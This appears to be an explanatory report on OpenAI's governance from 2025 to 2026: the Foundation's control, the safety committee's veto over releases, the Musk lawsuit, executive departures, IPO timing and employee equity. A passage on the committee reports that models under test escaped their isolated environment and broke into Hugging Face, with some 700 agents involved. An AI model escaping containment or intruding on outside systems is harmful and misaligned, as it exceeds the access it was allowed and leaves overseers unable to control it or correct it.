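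The other shareholders have one way to act against the board. Shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of them in any twelve months. If each ordinary share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against removal, the others need about 90% of the remaining shares. On a board of nine, they could then remove three directors in a year, but the Foundation would choose the replacements.

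The Foundation could lose control by giving up its Class N share, and the agreement with California leaves that decision to the Foundation's own directors.

### Who can stop a model, and when

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, not the company's. It can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk tests, but it does not ordinarily approve each release. Stokel-Walker writes that under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for judging whether a model is too dangerous to release, staff usually advise and Altman or someone designated in his place decides.

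Imagine that OpenAI has finished a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer networks. Its testers want two more months to build safeguards, but a competitor is about to release something similar.

1. **Staff:** The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, assesses the model and recommends waiting. It cannot block the release.
2. **The chief executive:** Altman considers the advice and decides to release the model now.
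3. **The committee:** Its members can order the two-month delay. They may consider whether a competitor's less careful model would do more harm if OpenAI waited, since that bears on the mission, but they may not consider lost sales.
4. **The company's board:** The directors cannot lawfully overrule the committee, because OpenAI promised California a contract giving it an "effective approval right" on safety. If they ignored it, the Foundation could enforce the contract or replace them, and new directors could dismiss Altman.
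5. **The attorneys general:** If the committee wrongly let the model through, either state could go to court and argue that the Foundation's directors had breached their duty to the mission. But OpenAI need not notify the states before a release, so they would probably act only afterward.

Investors have no vote on any of this. Microsoft could object, and employees could threaten to resign as they did in 2023, but neither could order the release.

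The outcome would be less certain if the testers were instead worried that the model might put many people out of work. The committee's veto covers "safety and security", which the company's articles do not define. A document from September 2024 sets out the committee's authority in more detail, but OpenAI has not published it. If "safety and security" does not include mass unemployment, the committee has no veto, and the directors may weigh the harm against the revenue.

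### How the committee has used its power

The best evidence that the committee uses its power comes from its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. He testified in 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Its requests for more information had held up other releases, and he said nobody at the company had pushed back. This is more than critics of the restructuring had reason to expect. But Kolter was describing his own committee, and the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or why. A company might readily accept a short delay and still resist one that made it lose its lead over competitors.

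On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was still testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Around 700 AI agents took part. Not For Private Gain recounts that OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server, OpenAI patched it and resumed cybersecurity tests within days.

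The committee's remit covers how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, so it could have intervened. Nobody outside knows whether the committee was told about the earlier warnings and let the tests continue, or wasn't told, much like the directors who learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. OpenAI has since assigned the committee to oversee its investigation of the incident.

Lack of staff may be part of the problem. According to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, the committee had four members at the restructuring, all part-time directors. In September 2026 the campaign found no sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may have meant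 only that the Foundation does no research, but that is still a strange way to describe the body that holds the veto.

That month the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later advised the US government on testing advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation states that in his government role he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Like Kolter, he attends the company's board meetings without a vote. According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026), he warned on joining that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Someone willing to say that in public is unlikely to approve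 managers' proposals automatically, but he is only one member of the committee.

### Directors who serve on both boards

When the restructuring closed, all but one of the Foundation's eight directors, Kolter, also sat on the company's board. Since then OpenAI has added two bankers to both boards and Christiano to the Foundation's alone, so nine of the Foundation's eleven directors now serve on both. The Foundation has the power to appoint the company's directors, so most of its own directors are appointing themselves to the company's board.

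Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals would have. But she told Stokel-Walker that for directors with a seat on the commercial board, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen was more critical, calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He overlooks November 2023, when the nonprofit's directors tried to do so and lost. Kolter has also since testified to the two delays. But Weissman is right that the Foundation has yet to win a serious public dispute with the company.

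Overlapping boards might also protect the people already in charge. Not For Private Gain notes that if the directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's special share mostly strengthens them against large shareholders such as Microsoft. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering such powers to resist a takeover by Musk, who had just offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets.

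OpenAI says it put the same people on both boards "to avoid fragmented governance", and its history partly supports this reason. The directors of 2023 were independent of the business but poorly informed about it, and they misjudged how staff and investors would react. Research on companies owned by foundations, which are more common in Europe, supports both sides. The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* summarizes findings that some separation between a foundation's directors and the company's managers helps keep profit from becoming the priority, and others that such companies do well when the foundation's directors feel like owners. Directors can feel like owners without serving on the company's board, as long as they receive the same information. Kolter and Christiano already attend that board's meetings on those terms, and the Foundation could arrange the same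 for more of its directors.

The settlement moved slightly in this direction by requiring a second Foundation-only director within a year. California's text called for a "current" director to take that role, which suggests that an existing member would leave the company's board, but OpenAI recruited Christiano instead. Even the highly critical *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that this met the requirement, though it calls it the "bare minimum". Dual directors must also take annual training on their separate duties, but training cannot remove the conflict.

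### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, sued in 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. He claimed that they had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped. OpenAI argued, among other defenses, that Musk had waited too long to sue and had himself acted improperly by trying to hire away its employees for a competing company.

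The trial took place in Oakland in spring 2026. On May 18 a nine-member jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day. She said there was so much evidence for it that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", according to Fortune (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

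OpenAI won the case, but no court has ruled that it honored its charitable purpose. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that because the jury found the claims were filed too late, it did not need to decide whether Microsoft had assisted a breach or whether Musk had acted improperly. The verdict also did not address the 2025 settlement, which the attorneys general can still enforce.

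Enforcement now rests largely with the state attorneys general, since usually only a charity's directors and the state can sue to enforce its purpose. California's attorney general has confirmed that his office is investigating OpenAI, according to Bracy. The trial also helped the critics, because Kolter and Taylor testified under oath about how the Foundation works.

### Employees and suppliers as a cause of mission drift

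Most of the safeguards in the settlement protect the mission from shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published before OpenAI reversed its first plan, argues that AI companies have been guarding against shareholders when the main pressure toward profit comes from employees and suppliers.

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" in writing about public companies. Suppose a million small shareholders would all prefer their company not to pollute, and a bidder offers a higher price for their shares because it plans to pollute. Each shareholder knows that one sale will not decide the outcome, so each sells. Directors who foresee this may start polluting first, to raise the share price and keep the bidder away.

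OpenAI and Anthropic had no such crowd of small shareholders when the Harvard chapter appeared. According to the chapter, they had "superstakeholders" instead: employees and technology suppliers who own a share of future profits and also provide something the company cannot do without. This argument has four premises, some much stronger than others.

The restructuring is good evidence against the chapter's claim that the threat from ordinary shareholders is "virtually nonexistent". Investors could not vote out OpenAI's old structure, but they made billions of dollars that the company needed conditional on removing that structure. SoftBank had influence because OpenAI needed its $22.5 billion, much as researchers had influence in 2023 because OpenAI needed their skills. An investor can push a company that needs its money toward profit without being an employee or a supplier.

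**Owning equity makes employees and suppliers favor profit.** The planned share sale of 2023 supports this, since Altman's dismissal put it at risk. According to the chapter, people on a fixed salary also prefer a stable employer, while people with equity accept more risk for a larger gain. But equity can also make people cautious, because their shares would be worthless if a disaster ruined OpenAI. People also have other motives. Twelve former employees filed a brief supporting Musk's challenge to the conversion, though they could no longer threaten to resign.

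In November 2023, OpenAI plainly could not do without Microsoft or its own researchers. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would effectively stop if Microsoft cut off its servers. OpenAI depends less on any single supplier now that Amazon is also a partner, but its researchers remain hard to replace, especially if many leave at once.

The chapter's claim that there is no counterbalance was right about 2023, when no outside authority stepped in to support the board. In 2025, however, two attorneys general with no equity in OpenAI made it abandon a plan that its investors wanted. The chapter's conclusion allows for this, since it warns against leaving the problem to private arrangements. The attorneys general had this power only because OpenAI began as a charity, so their success offers little guidance on restraining a developer that never was one.

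The first and last premises are therefore too strong as stated. A narrower claim still holds: anyone who can withhold something OpenAI badly needs has power over it, regardless of the voting rules, and many of these people profit when OpenAI does. The chapter also says that its account of what happened inside OpenAI is partly speculation.

The restructuring has arguably given the Foundation a similar interest in profit. It used to have a very small stake and a claim on profits that might never come, but now nearly all its wealth depends on OpenAI's value. Its directors are not allowed to consider shareholders' returns in safety decisions. But they could sincerely believe that a richer Foundation would cure more diseases, and so come to see a profitable release as good for the mission.

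The chapter's main remedy is to give employees more shares if the company meets its safety goals over about three years and fewer if it has accidents. The chapter acknowledges that safety is hard to measure and that some harms may appear long after the shares have paid out. The Foundation's warrant runs for 15 years, long enough to reflect many of those later harms, but its payout depends entirely on the share price.

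## OpenAI's hired executives and the return of its founders, 2025 to 2026

While OpenAI was settling its legal structure, Altman was building a team of experienced managers under him. Fidji Simo came from Instacart to run products, Sarah Friar from the neighborhood network Nextdoor to run finance, and Denise Dresser from Slack to run sales. They joined Brad Lightcap, a long-serving deputy who ran operations. By the end of August 2026, only Friar of the four had kept her job, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, had taken charge of product, sales and infrastructure.

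### What the executives were there to do

Brad Lightcap joined OpenAI in 2018 as finance chief of what he called a "sleepy nonprofit" and became chief operating officer four years later, according to Nusca's *What an expanded mandate means for OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap* (2025). He had already worked with Altman at Y Combinator, an early-stage investor that Altman used to run. In March 2025 Altman put him in charge of OpenAI's business and day-to-day operations, which included strategy, partnerships and infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025). Nusca called this "CEO stuff" and wondered whether Lightcap might be the next chief executive.

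Six weeks later Altman gave Simo many of the same responsibilities. She had spent a year on OpenAI's board and had led Instacart through its IPO in 2023. As chief executive of Applications, she would run the teams that turn research into products and sell them. In a message to staff that OpenAI (2025) published, Altman wrote that Simo would help the company's "traditional" functions grow. He continued to supervise research, computing and safety himself, and said he would stay closely involved in important decisions elsewhere.

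Friar had joined OpenAI in 2024. She was finance chief of the payments company Square when it went public in 2015. In *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, Estrada (2026) expects her to play a leading part in OpenAI's listing.

Dresser became OpenAI's first chief revenue officer in December 2025, after 14 years at Slack and its parent company, Salesforce. OpenAI (2025) put her in charge of worldwide revenue from business customers and of keeping those customers satisfied. The Associated Press's *Slack CEO leaves Salesforce to become OpenAI's first revenue chief* (2025) described the appointment as "a message to wary investors" that OpenAI was serious about making a profit. Investors had reason to be wary because OpenAI was losing money and had promised more than $1 trillion to suppliers of chips and computing.

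People who buy shares in an IPO expect a company to forecast its sales and then meet the forecast. Large customers make this easier because they sign long contracts and renew them, but the company needs someone who knows how to sell to them. Altman and Brockman had never run a listed company, but Simo and Friar had both taken companies public, and Dresser had spent her career selling software to large businesses.

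### The departures of 2026

The table lists the main changes. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI reshuffles leadership as health issues force key executives to step back* describe the April changes. PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026) covers those in July, and *OpenAI高管离职潮背后 布罗克曼重掌大权备战IPO* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, covers the data center chief's exit in August.

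| Date in 2026 | Executive | Change | Who took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 3 | Fidji Simo | Went on medical leave | Brockman (product); Friar, Dresser and strategy chief Jason Kwon (business and operations) |
| April 3 | Brad Lightcap | Moved from chief operating officer to "special projects" | Dresser (most duties); Kwon (government work) |
| April 3 | Kate Rouch, marketing chief | Stepped down | Gary Briggs, temporarily |
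| July 9 | Fidji Simo | Gave up her full-time job and became an adviser | Brockman, Friar and Kwon |
| Mid-August | Denise Dresser | Agreed to leave after a handover | Dali Rajic, from the cybersecurity firm Wiz |
| Mid-August | Brad Lightcap | Announced that he was leaving | No successor, since he had already given up his old job |
| Later in August | Chris Malone, data center chief | Left | Sachin Katti, who leads infrastructure under Brockman |

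These were the best-known departures. More than a dozen leaders left between January and late August, according to 24matins' *OpenAI secoué par une vague de départs au sommet* (2026).

Simo and Rouch stepped back because they were ill. Rouch was recovering from cancer. Simo has an autoimmune disease that affects her nervous system, and she told staff that she had "pushed a little too far" and needed new treatment, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Restructures Top Team Ahead Of IPO, CMO To Step Down*. But illness doesn't explain why OpenAI gave most of Simo's product work to a founder instead of hiring another chief executive of Applications.

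Simo may also have kept more influence than her new title suggests. *万亿IPO前夜的OpenAI* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays a Financial Times report in which two people close to OpenAI said she still spoke to staff almost daily in August. OpenAI said she was carrying out her advisory role as planned.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026) reports that in his new job Lightcap would oversee a joint venture with private equity firms to sell software to businesses. But he left within about four months, and insiders told the Financial Times that other leaders had also moved to new or vaguely defined jobs shortly before they left. OpenAI attributed Malone's exit to a reorganization of the infrastructure team, which had lowered his rank.

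When OpenAI announced Dresser's exit, it praised her for building the sales team and said she would help with the handover, according to Tarre (2026) in *OpenAI appoints Dali Rajic as Chief Revenue Officer*. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*, however, reports that Brockman had told her by phone that her time at the company was ending. She had been there eight months, and the number of businesses using OpenAI's products had doubled in a year to more than two million.

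Brockman has not said publicly why he wanted a change. He may simply have thought that Rajic would sell more. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI's new revenue chief has a simple mission*, writes that Rajic has a reputation as one of the most disciplined sales leaders in the industry.

Disagreement over safety is harder to establish as a reason for the 2026 departures. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team on controlling very advanced AI, said publicly when he resigned in 2024 that safety had come second to "shiny products". Chloé Bakalar, Josh Achiam and Johannes Heidecke, who had all worked on safety or ethics, left in 2026. Their exits worried colleagues, but the timing alone doesn't show that they left in protest.

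OpenAI told the Financial Times that the departures were part of simplifying the company before an IPO, and that it moved unusually fast and was not afraid to reorganize. Altman attributed the departures to rapid growth. Both explanations are plausible for some of the exits. But OpenAI had reorganized nearly six times by mid-August, about once every five or six weeks, and a sales chief can hardly build a dependable organization when its structure changes that often.

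### How Brockman came to run most of the company

Brockman built much of OpenAI's early infrastructure, but he lost most of his management duties when Altman became chief executive in 2019, according to 中财网. In 2023 he quit within hours of Altman's dismissal and returned with him.

Brockman's responsibilities grew each time someone left in 2026. He took over product when Simo went on leave in April, including a planned "super app" that would combine ChatGPT with OpenAI's coding tool and web browser. That arrangement became permanent in July. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing The Verge, recounts that a further reorganization gave him the "scaling" arm, which contains nearly all of the commercial business. Simo had provided the welcoming quotation when OpenAI announced Dresser's appointment in 2025, but Brockman provided it when the company announced her successor.

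By December, Brockman oversaw more than half of the company, according to a Financial Times profile cited in Lichtenberg (2026), *OpenAI’s ‘leader in waiting’ Greg Brockman on going public*. His listed areas were computing infrastructure, engineering, product, design, revenue and marketing, but not research or finance. The profile called him the most plausible successor to Altman, but OpenAI has announced no plan for him to take over. When an interviewer asked whether the company might have a new chief executive by the time it went public, he responded by describing how often he and Altman phone each other.

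OpenAI still has hired managers. Rajic is an outsider with much the same background as Dresser, and Katti runs infrastructure day to day. But a founder is now directly above them, where Altman had once placed Simo.

### Preparing for an IPO, then postponing it

On June 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission. A confidential submission lets a company answer the regulator's questions before the public sees its accounts, and does not commit it to selling shares. OpenAI's *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) explained, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it." OpenAI had not chosen a date for an IPO and said it might take a while, because some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company.

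In July the heads of two banks joined the boards of both the Foundation and the company. David Vélez founded and runs Nubank, a Latin American digital bank with more than 135 million customers. Robin Vince runs BNY, a US bank more than 240 years old, and was previously chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI adds Nubank CEO David Vélez and BNY Mellon CEO Robin Vince* (2026) reports that Vince also joined the audit committee, the group of directors that oversees a company's accounts and outside auditors.

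Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, called the appointments the clearest sign yet in OpenAI's governance that a listing was coming. They may also affect the balance of power, because directors supervise Altman and can dismiss him, whereas Simo and Dresser worked for him. Both bankers know how to question accounts, but neither has a background in AI safety. OpenAI addressed that separately when the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano in September.

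That month Altman ruled out an IPO in 2026. He told Fortune that recent events in AI safety made this "an ill-advised moment to go public". *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) reports that he wanted to work out what safety and alignment would require and how companies and governments could cooperate, and was happy to do that "as a private company". A few days earlier the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. OpenAI was also still dealing with the break-in at Hugging Face.

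Altman's reason has some merit. If a listed company held back a model for safety, its share price might fall at once and it would have to explain the lost sales to its shareholders within months, whereas a private company has fewer people to persuade.

But safety was probably not the only reason, because the date had already been slipping. People familiar with the plans told the Financial Times in mid-August, before Coxon's resignation, that the IPO would most likely move to 2027. OpenAI's finances and management also gave it reasons to wait:

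- **Revenue:** In August OpenAI's annualized revenue, its recent sales projected over a full year, was a little over $40 billion. Parekh puts Anthropic's at $65 billion, although the two companies count sales through partners differently.
- **Spending:** OpenAI expected to use up $85 billion of cash in 2028 alone, even if its sales doubled that year, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO*.
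- **Management:** The sales chief and the longtime operating chief were both on their way out. New investors would have had to judge a team that had barely started working together.

Anthropic faced the same public alarm about safety and still went public in November. Altman may still have been sincere, since two companies can weigh the same risk differently, and he may have had several reasons for a decision that suited him in every respect. Waiting also has a financial cost for OpenAI, because most of the money Amazon promised it depends on either an IPO or a technical milestone.

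OpenAI's finances looked worse by December. Annualized revenue had been flat at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below the company's target, and OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, compared with the $25 billion it had planned in February. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* that the company was also struggling to close a $20 billion funding round. These figures came too late to explain Altman's decision in September, but they make an early listing harder. Brockman said on December 8 that OpenAI would most likely list in 2027.

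### Mission, share price and Altman's lack of equity

In a Vanity Fair interview published in October, Altman said OpenAI would tell anyone thinking of buying its shares that "we are going to put the mission first". The interviewer asked what would happen if the company missed its profit targets and the share price fell. "Then it falls," Altman said. "Maybe it falls a lot, I don't know." He added that OpenAI was ready to grow its revenue more slowly than it could, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026).

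Altman's promise goes further than the law requires, since the 2025 settlement puts the mission ahead of profit only on safety and security. On everything else, whether the promise is kept depends on the people running the company.

Two months later Brockman told staff that OpenAI's "north star" would be "time-discounted revenue", which means that a dollar counts for less the later it arrives. At an illustrative discount of 40% a year, a project that brings in $100 million in six months is worth about $85 million today, while one that brings in $150 million in two years is worth about $77 million, so the smaller project ranks higher. He asked staff to look only about six months ahead when making plans, calling two years "an eternity in AI". He warned them that becoming a public company would bring "increasing scrutiny on our business metrics".

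The memo doesn't contradict Altman outright. A company can pursue revenue most of the time and still stop a dangerous model, and Brockman made exceptions for long-term bets such as drug development and for research on the most advanced reasoning models. Still, the memo is a strong example for critics who fear mission drift. The prospect of public shareholders had changed OpenAI's priorities before any had bought shares, much as directors in Hart and Zingales's account start polluting before the bidder arrives.

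Altman's promise is more credible because he holds no direct equity in OpenAI, only what he called a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old Y Combinator investment. He would therefore gain almost nothing financially from releasing a risky model to lift the share price.

Altman nevertheless regrets having taken no equity, which he said had turned out to be a "big trust-destroying thing". He explained that most people expect an executive to work partly for money and are suspicious of one who doesn't. When the interviewer suggested that he did it for power, he said that this "would be closer to true", and that he wanted the most interesting and influential job in the world. Shareholders usually try to restrain a chief executive by tying pay to results. That will not work well on someone who says there is nothing more he wants to buy, so the remaining way to restrain him is the board's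 power to dismiss him.

### Founder mode

The best-known argument for letting founders run large companies is Paul Graham's essay "Founder Mode", which he published in September 2024 after hearing a talk by Airbnb co-founder Brian Chesky. Graham co-founded Y Combinator and chose Altman to lead it in 2014.

People usually tell founders of growing companies to hire good people and leave them alone. Graham called this "manager mode". The chief executive tells each department head what to achieve but stays out of the details, because getting involved would be micromanagement. Chesky followed this advice at Airbnb, with poor results. He then studied how Steve Jobs had run Apple and took back control of the details. Airbnb became very profitable. Graham wrote that other successful founders who heard Chesky speak had had the same experience.

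He thought the advice failed because it came from people who had only managed companies that others had founded. It also left founders exposed to "professional fakers", his term for executives who were better at impressing their boss than at doing the work. A chief executive who hears about a department only from its head cannot spot them. Founders can bypass the department head because staff accept this from a founder. Jobs, for example, held an annual retreat for the 100 people he considered most important at Apple, whatever their rank.

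Graham wrote that founders would have to delegate more in a company of 2,000 people than in one of 20, and that the amount would depend on how far each manager had earned their trust. He also predicted that founders who were bad at delegating would use his idea as an excuse.

This argument is somewhat stronger at OpenAI because its departments compete for the same computing power. A chip serving ChatGPT users can't train the next model at the same time. If separate executives run product, sales and infrastructure, each has a reason to fight for a bigger share of that power, and someone above them has to decide how to divide it. Brockman knows the infrastructure well and now oversees all three. In December he described the business as obtaining computing power and reselling it "at a positive margin".

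Parekh also sees the changes as deliberate. He thinks OpenAI is turning from "a research lab with celebrity executives into an operating company with one operator". He argues that having fewer layers of management speeds up decisions and leaves fewer of the highest salaries to pay ahead of an IPO. He calls this normal preparation for a listing, though he finds it unusual for so many people to leave so close together. A large investor in OpenAI made a similar point to the Financial Times, while other investors worried about the turnover and a lack of strategic focus.

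OpenAI's results so far are little evidence that Graham is right. Annualized revenue rose 35% in the first part of the summer quarter, soon after Brockman's control of product became permanent. But a person told the Financial Times that most of OpenAI's recent growth came from a new model, GPT-5.6. Revenue then stalled in the autumn, which the Wall Street Journal blamed on a lukewarm reception for GPT-6.2. Sales seem to have depended more on how much customers liked the latest model than on who managed the sales team.

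The hired executives don't look like fakers either. In March, Simo told staff to stop being "distracted by side quests" and concentrate on the core business, and Brockman's supporters now credit him with the same discipline. She fell ill less than a year after she started, so nobody knows how she would have done. Dresser had eight months, during which the company kept changing. A single company can't settle whether founders manage better than hired executives, and statistical comparisons across many companies are a better test.

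### Power in the hands of two founders

The opposite worry is that too much now depends on Altman and Brockman. Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reports that on the day OpenAI announced its confidential filing, Altman published a post arguing that a handful of companies or governments should not control AI. But control inside OpenAI was becoming more concentrated. One person familiar with the company told the Financial Times that internal politics were fierce and executives were competing for Altman's attention. Brockman told CNBC that different leaders had suited different eras of the company, but "I'm a constant, Sam is a constant".

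Altman and Brockman have less legal power than many founders. They lead OpenAI but do not control it, because the Foundation chooses the directors, who can dismiss either man, and Altman has almost no shares to vote. Other senior executives, including Friar and Kwon, also remain, and some employees have openly resisted Brockman's plans.

The events of 2023 are a reason not to rely on legal terms alone. The directors could act against Altman only because Sutskever and Murati, who were senior enough to see how he worked, told them what they had seen. An executive who has been at OpenAI for a few months, and who got the job when a founder removed their predecessor, has seen less of how the company is run, and has more to lose by reporting a problem to the directors. The whistleblower hotline doesn't help if that risk keeps people from using it.

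Safety work raises a similar problem. In late July OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which had assessed whether models could cause severe or catastrophic harm, and moved its senior members into existing teams to cover areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Brockman said that stronger models needed more robust safeguards, and that the company was building safety work more deeply into model development. This could work well because people inside a team hear about problems sooner than outside reviewers. But they may also find it harder to object when their colleagues want to release a product, and Brockman was also the executive responsible for revenue. The Foundation's safety committee can still overrule him if someone tells it about a problem.

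Simo's departure also left OpenAI without an obvious successor to Altman from outside the founding group. Commentators had once suggested Lightcap as a successor too. If the directors wanted to replace Altman again, the most plausible candidate would be Brockman, who resigned in protest when the board removed Altman in 2023.

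## OpenAI employees as shareholders and critics

Many OpenAI employees have a financial stake in the company because they own shares. They also have influence over it because their skills would be hard to replace. Both helped Altman in November 2023, when nearly all the staff threatened to leave unless he came back. Since then, employees have used that influence against the company's leaders, with mixed success.

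### How employees sell their shares

Employees usually earn their shares over several years, and shares they have fully earned are called vested. Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell because no stock exchange lists them, so an OpenAI researcher could have $20 million in shares and still need a mortgage to buy a house.

In a tender offer, a company arranges for employees to sell some of their shares. The company sets the price, decides who may take part and how much each person may sell, and finds a buyer. Each employee then chooses how much to offer. If an outside investor buys the shares, the money goes to the employees, not the company.

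Staff sold "profit units", or rights to future profits, in an early tender that valued OpenAI at about $27 billion, according to Victor and Woo in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*. The sales have since grown much larger. The 2024 and 2026 totals below come from a Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), and Fortune (2025) describes the $1 billion purchase.

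| Date | Amount sold | OpenAI's valuation | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | $1.5 billion | $157 billion | SoftBank |
| Mid-2025 | $1 billion | $300 billion | SoftBank |
| October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Thrive Capital, SoftBank and others |
| August 2026 | About $7 billion | $852 billion | OpenAI itself |

The rules of a share sale can favor current employees over former ones. In late 2024, eligible current OpenAI employees could each sell up to $10 million of shares, but the company guaranteed former employees only $2 million each, according to Fortune (2024). SoftBank had agreed to buy $1.6 billion of the $2 billion on offer, so up to $400 million of shares might have had no buyer.

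The October 2025 sale was also a way to keep staff. Meta was offering some researchers pay packages of $100 million or more, and Ghaffary (2025), in *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk’s SpaceX*, notes that a share sale could help OpenAI persuade people to turn them down. At investors' request, OpenAI tripled the limit on sales to $30 million a person, and about 75 people sold that much, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. Together they received roughly $2.25 billion, a third of the total. The more than 500 other sellers averaged about $8 million each.

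OpenAI would have let employees sell over $10 billion of shares in that sale, but they sold less. A person familiar with the sale told Ghaffary that this could be a sign of confidence in the company. The employees who kept their shares did well at first, since OpenAI's valuation reached $852 billion within six months.

Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* reports that OpenAI bought the employees' shares with its own money in August 2026. Javier Avalos, who runs the data firm Caplight, said companies come under pressure to arrange sales once employees have held vested shares for some time. The buyback was expensive for a company already spending far more than it earned. It also meant no outside investor had to agree that the shares were worth the price.

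Selling shares can make employees more independent, because someone with $8 million in the bank can afford to resign on principle. But OpenAI decides who may take part in the next sale. Employees whose wealth is still mostly in OpenAI shares therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even after they leave.

### The exit agreements of 2024

For several years OpenAI used this dependence to discourage former employees from criticizing it. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage it, and that anyone who refused could lose vested equity. The agreement also barred signers from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to handle AGI responsibly, refused to sign. He said the equity he stood to lose made up about 85% of his family's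 net worth.

Sutskever and Jan Leike had resigned that week. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, announced her departure a few days later and suggested that the company was sowing divisions, according to Fortune (2024).

Altman said that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to do so. His signature made his explanation harder to accept, though it doesn't prove he was lying, since executives sign many documents they haven't read closely. The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out, because few people would risk losing most of their savings.

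OpenAI removed the provision, told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released most of them from the promise not to criticize it.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because they mainly cover illegal acts, and many of the dangers that worried them were not yet regulated. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The group asked AI companies to make four commitments:

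- **No gag agreements:** Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics by withholding vested equity.
- **Anonymous reporting:** Employees could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization.
- **Open criticism:** Current and former employees could discuss risks in public, provided they protected trade secrets.
- **A last resort:** Companies would not retaliate against employees who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

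OpenAI largely met the first request by dropping its exit terms. Its whistleblower hotline met part of the second, although a hotline to a company's own directors does not replace an independent organization. OpenAI did not adopt the last request, which is the hardest for a company to accept because each employee would decide whether the other channels had failed.

### The dispute over Brockman's political donations

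In autumn 2026 the press learned that OpenAI's staff had spent months objecting to Greg Brockman's political donations. He and his wife, Anna, had given $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections). The group supports pro-AI candidates for Congress and had announced that the couple would give another $25 million in 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Brockman said he had given the money in a personal capacity, but some employees saw it as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation.

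OpenAI itself did not donate to super PACs. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, had told staff in a memo that they could support whomever they liked but that the company would not make such donations. He told CNN that OpenAI wanted to keep control of its political spending, Gold reports in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*. At a tense meeting in May 2026, employees pressed Lehane to clarify the company's relationship with Leading the Future, one of them told Transformer for its article *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Employees were also unhappy that OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill shielding AI companies from liability.

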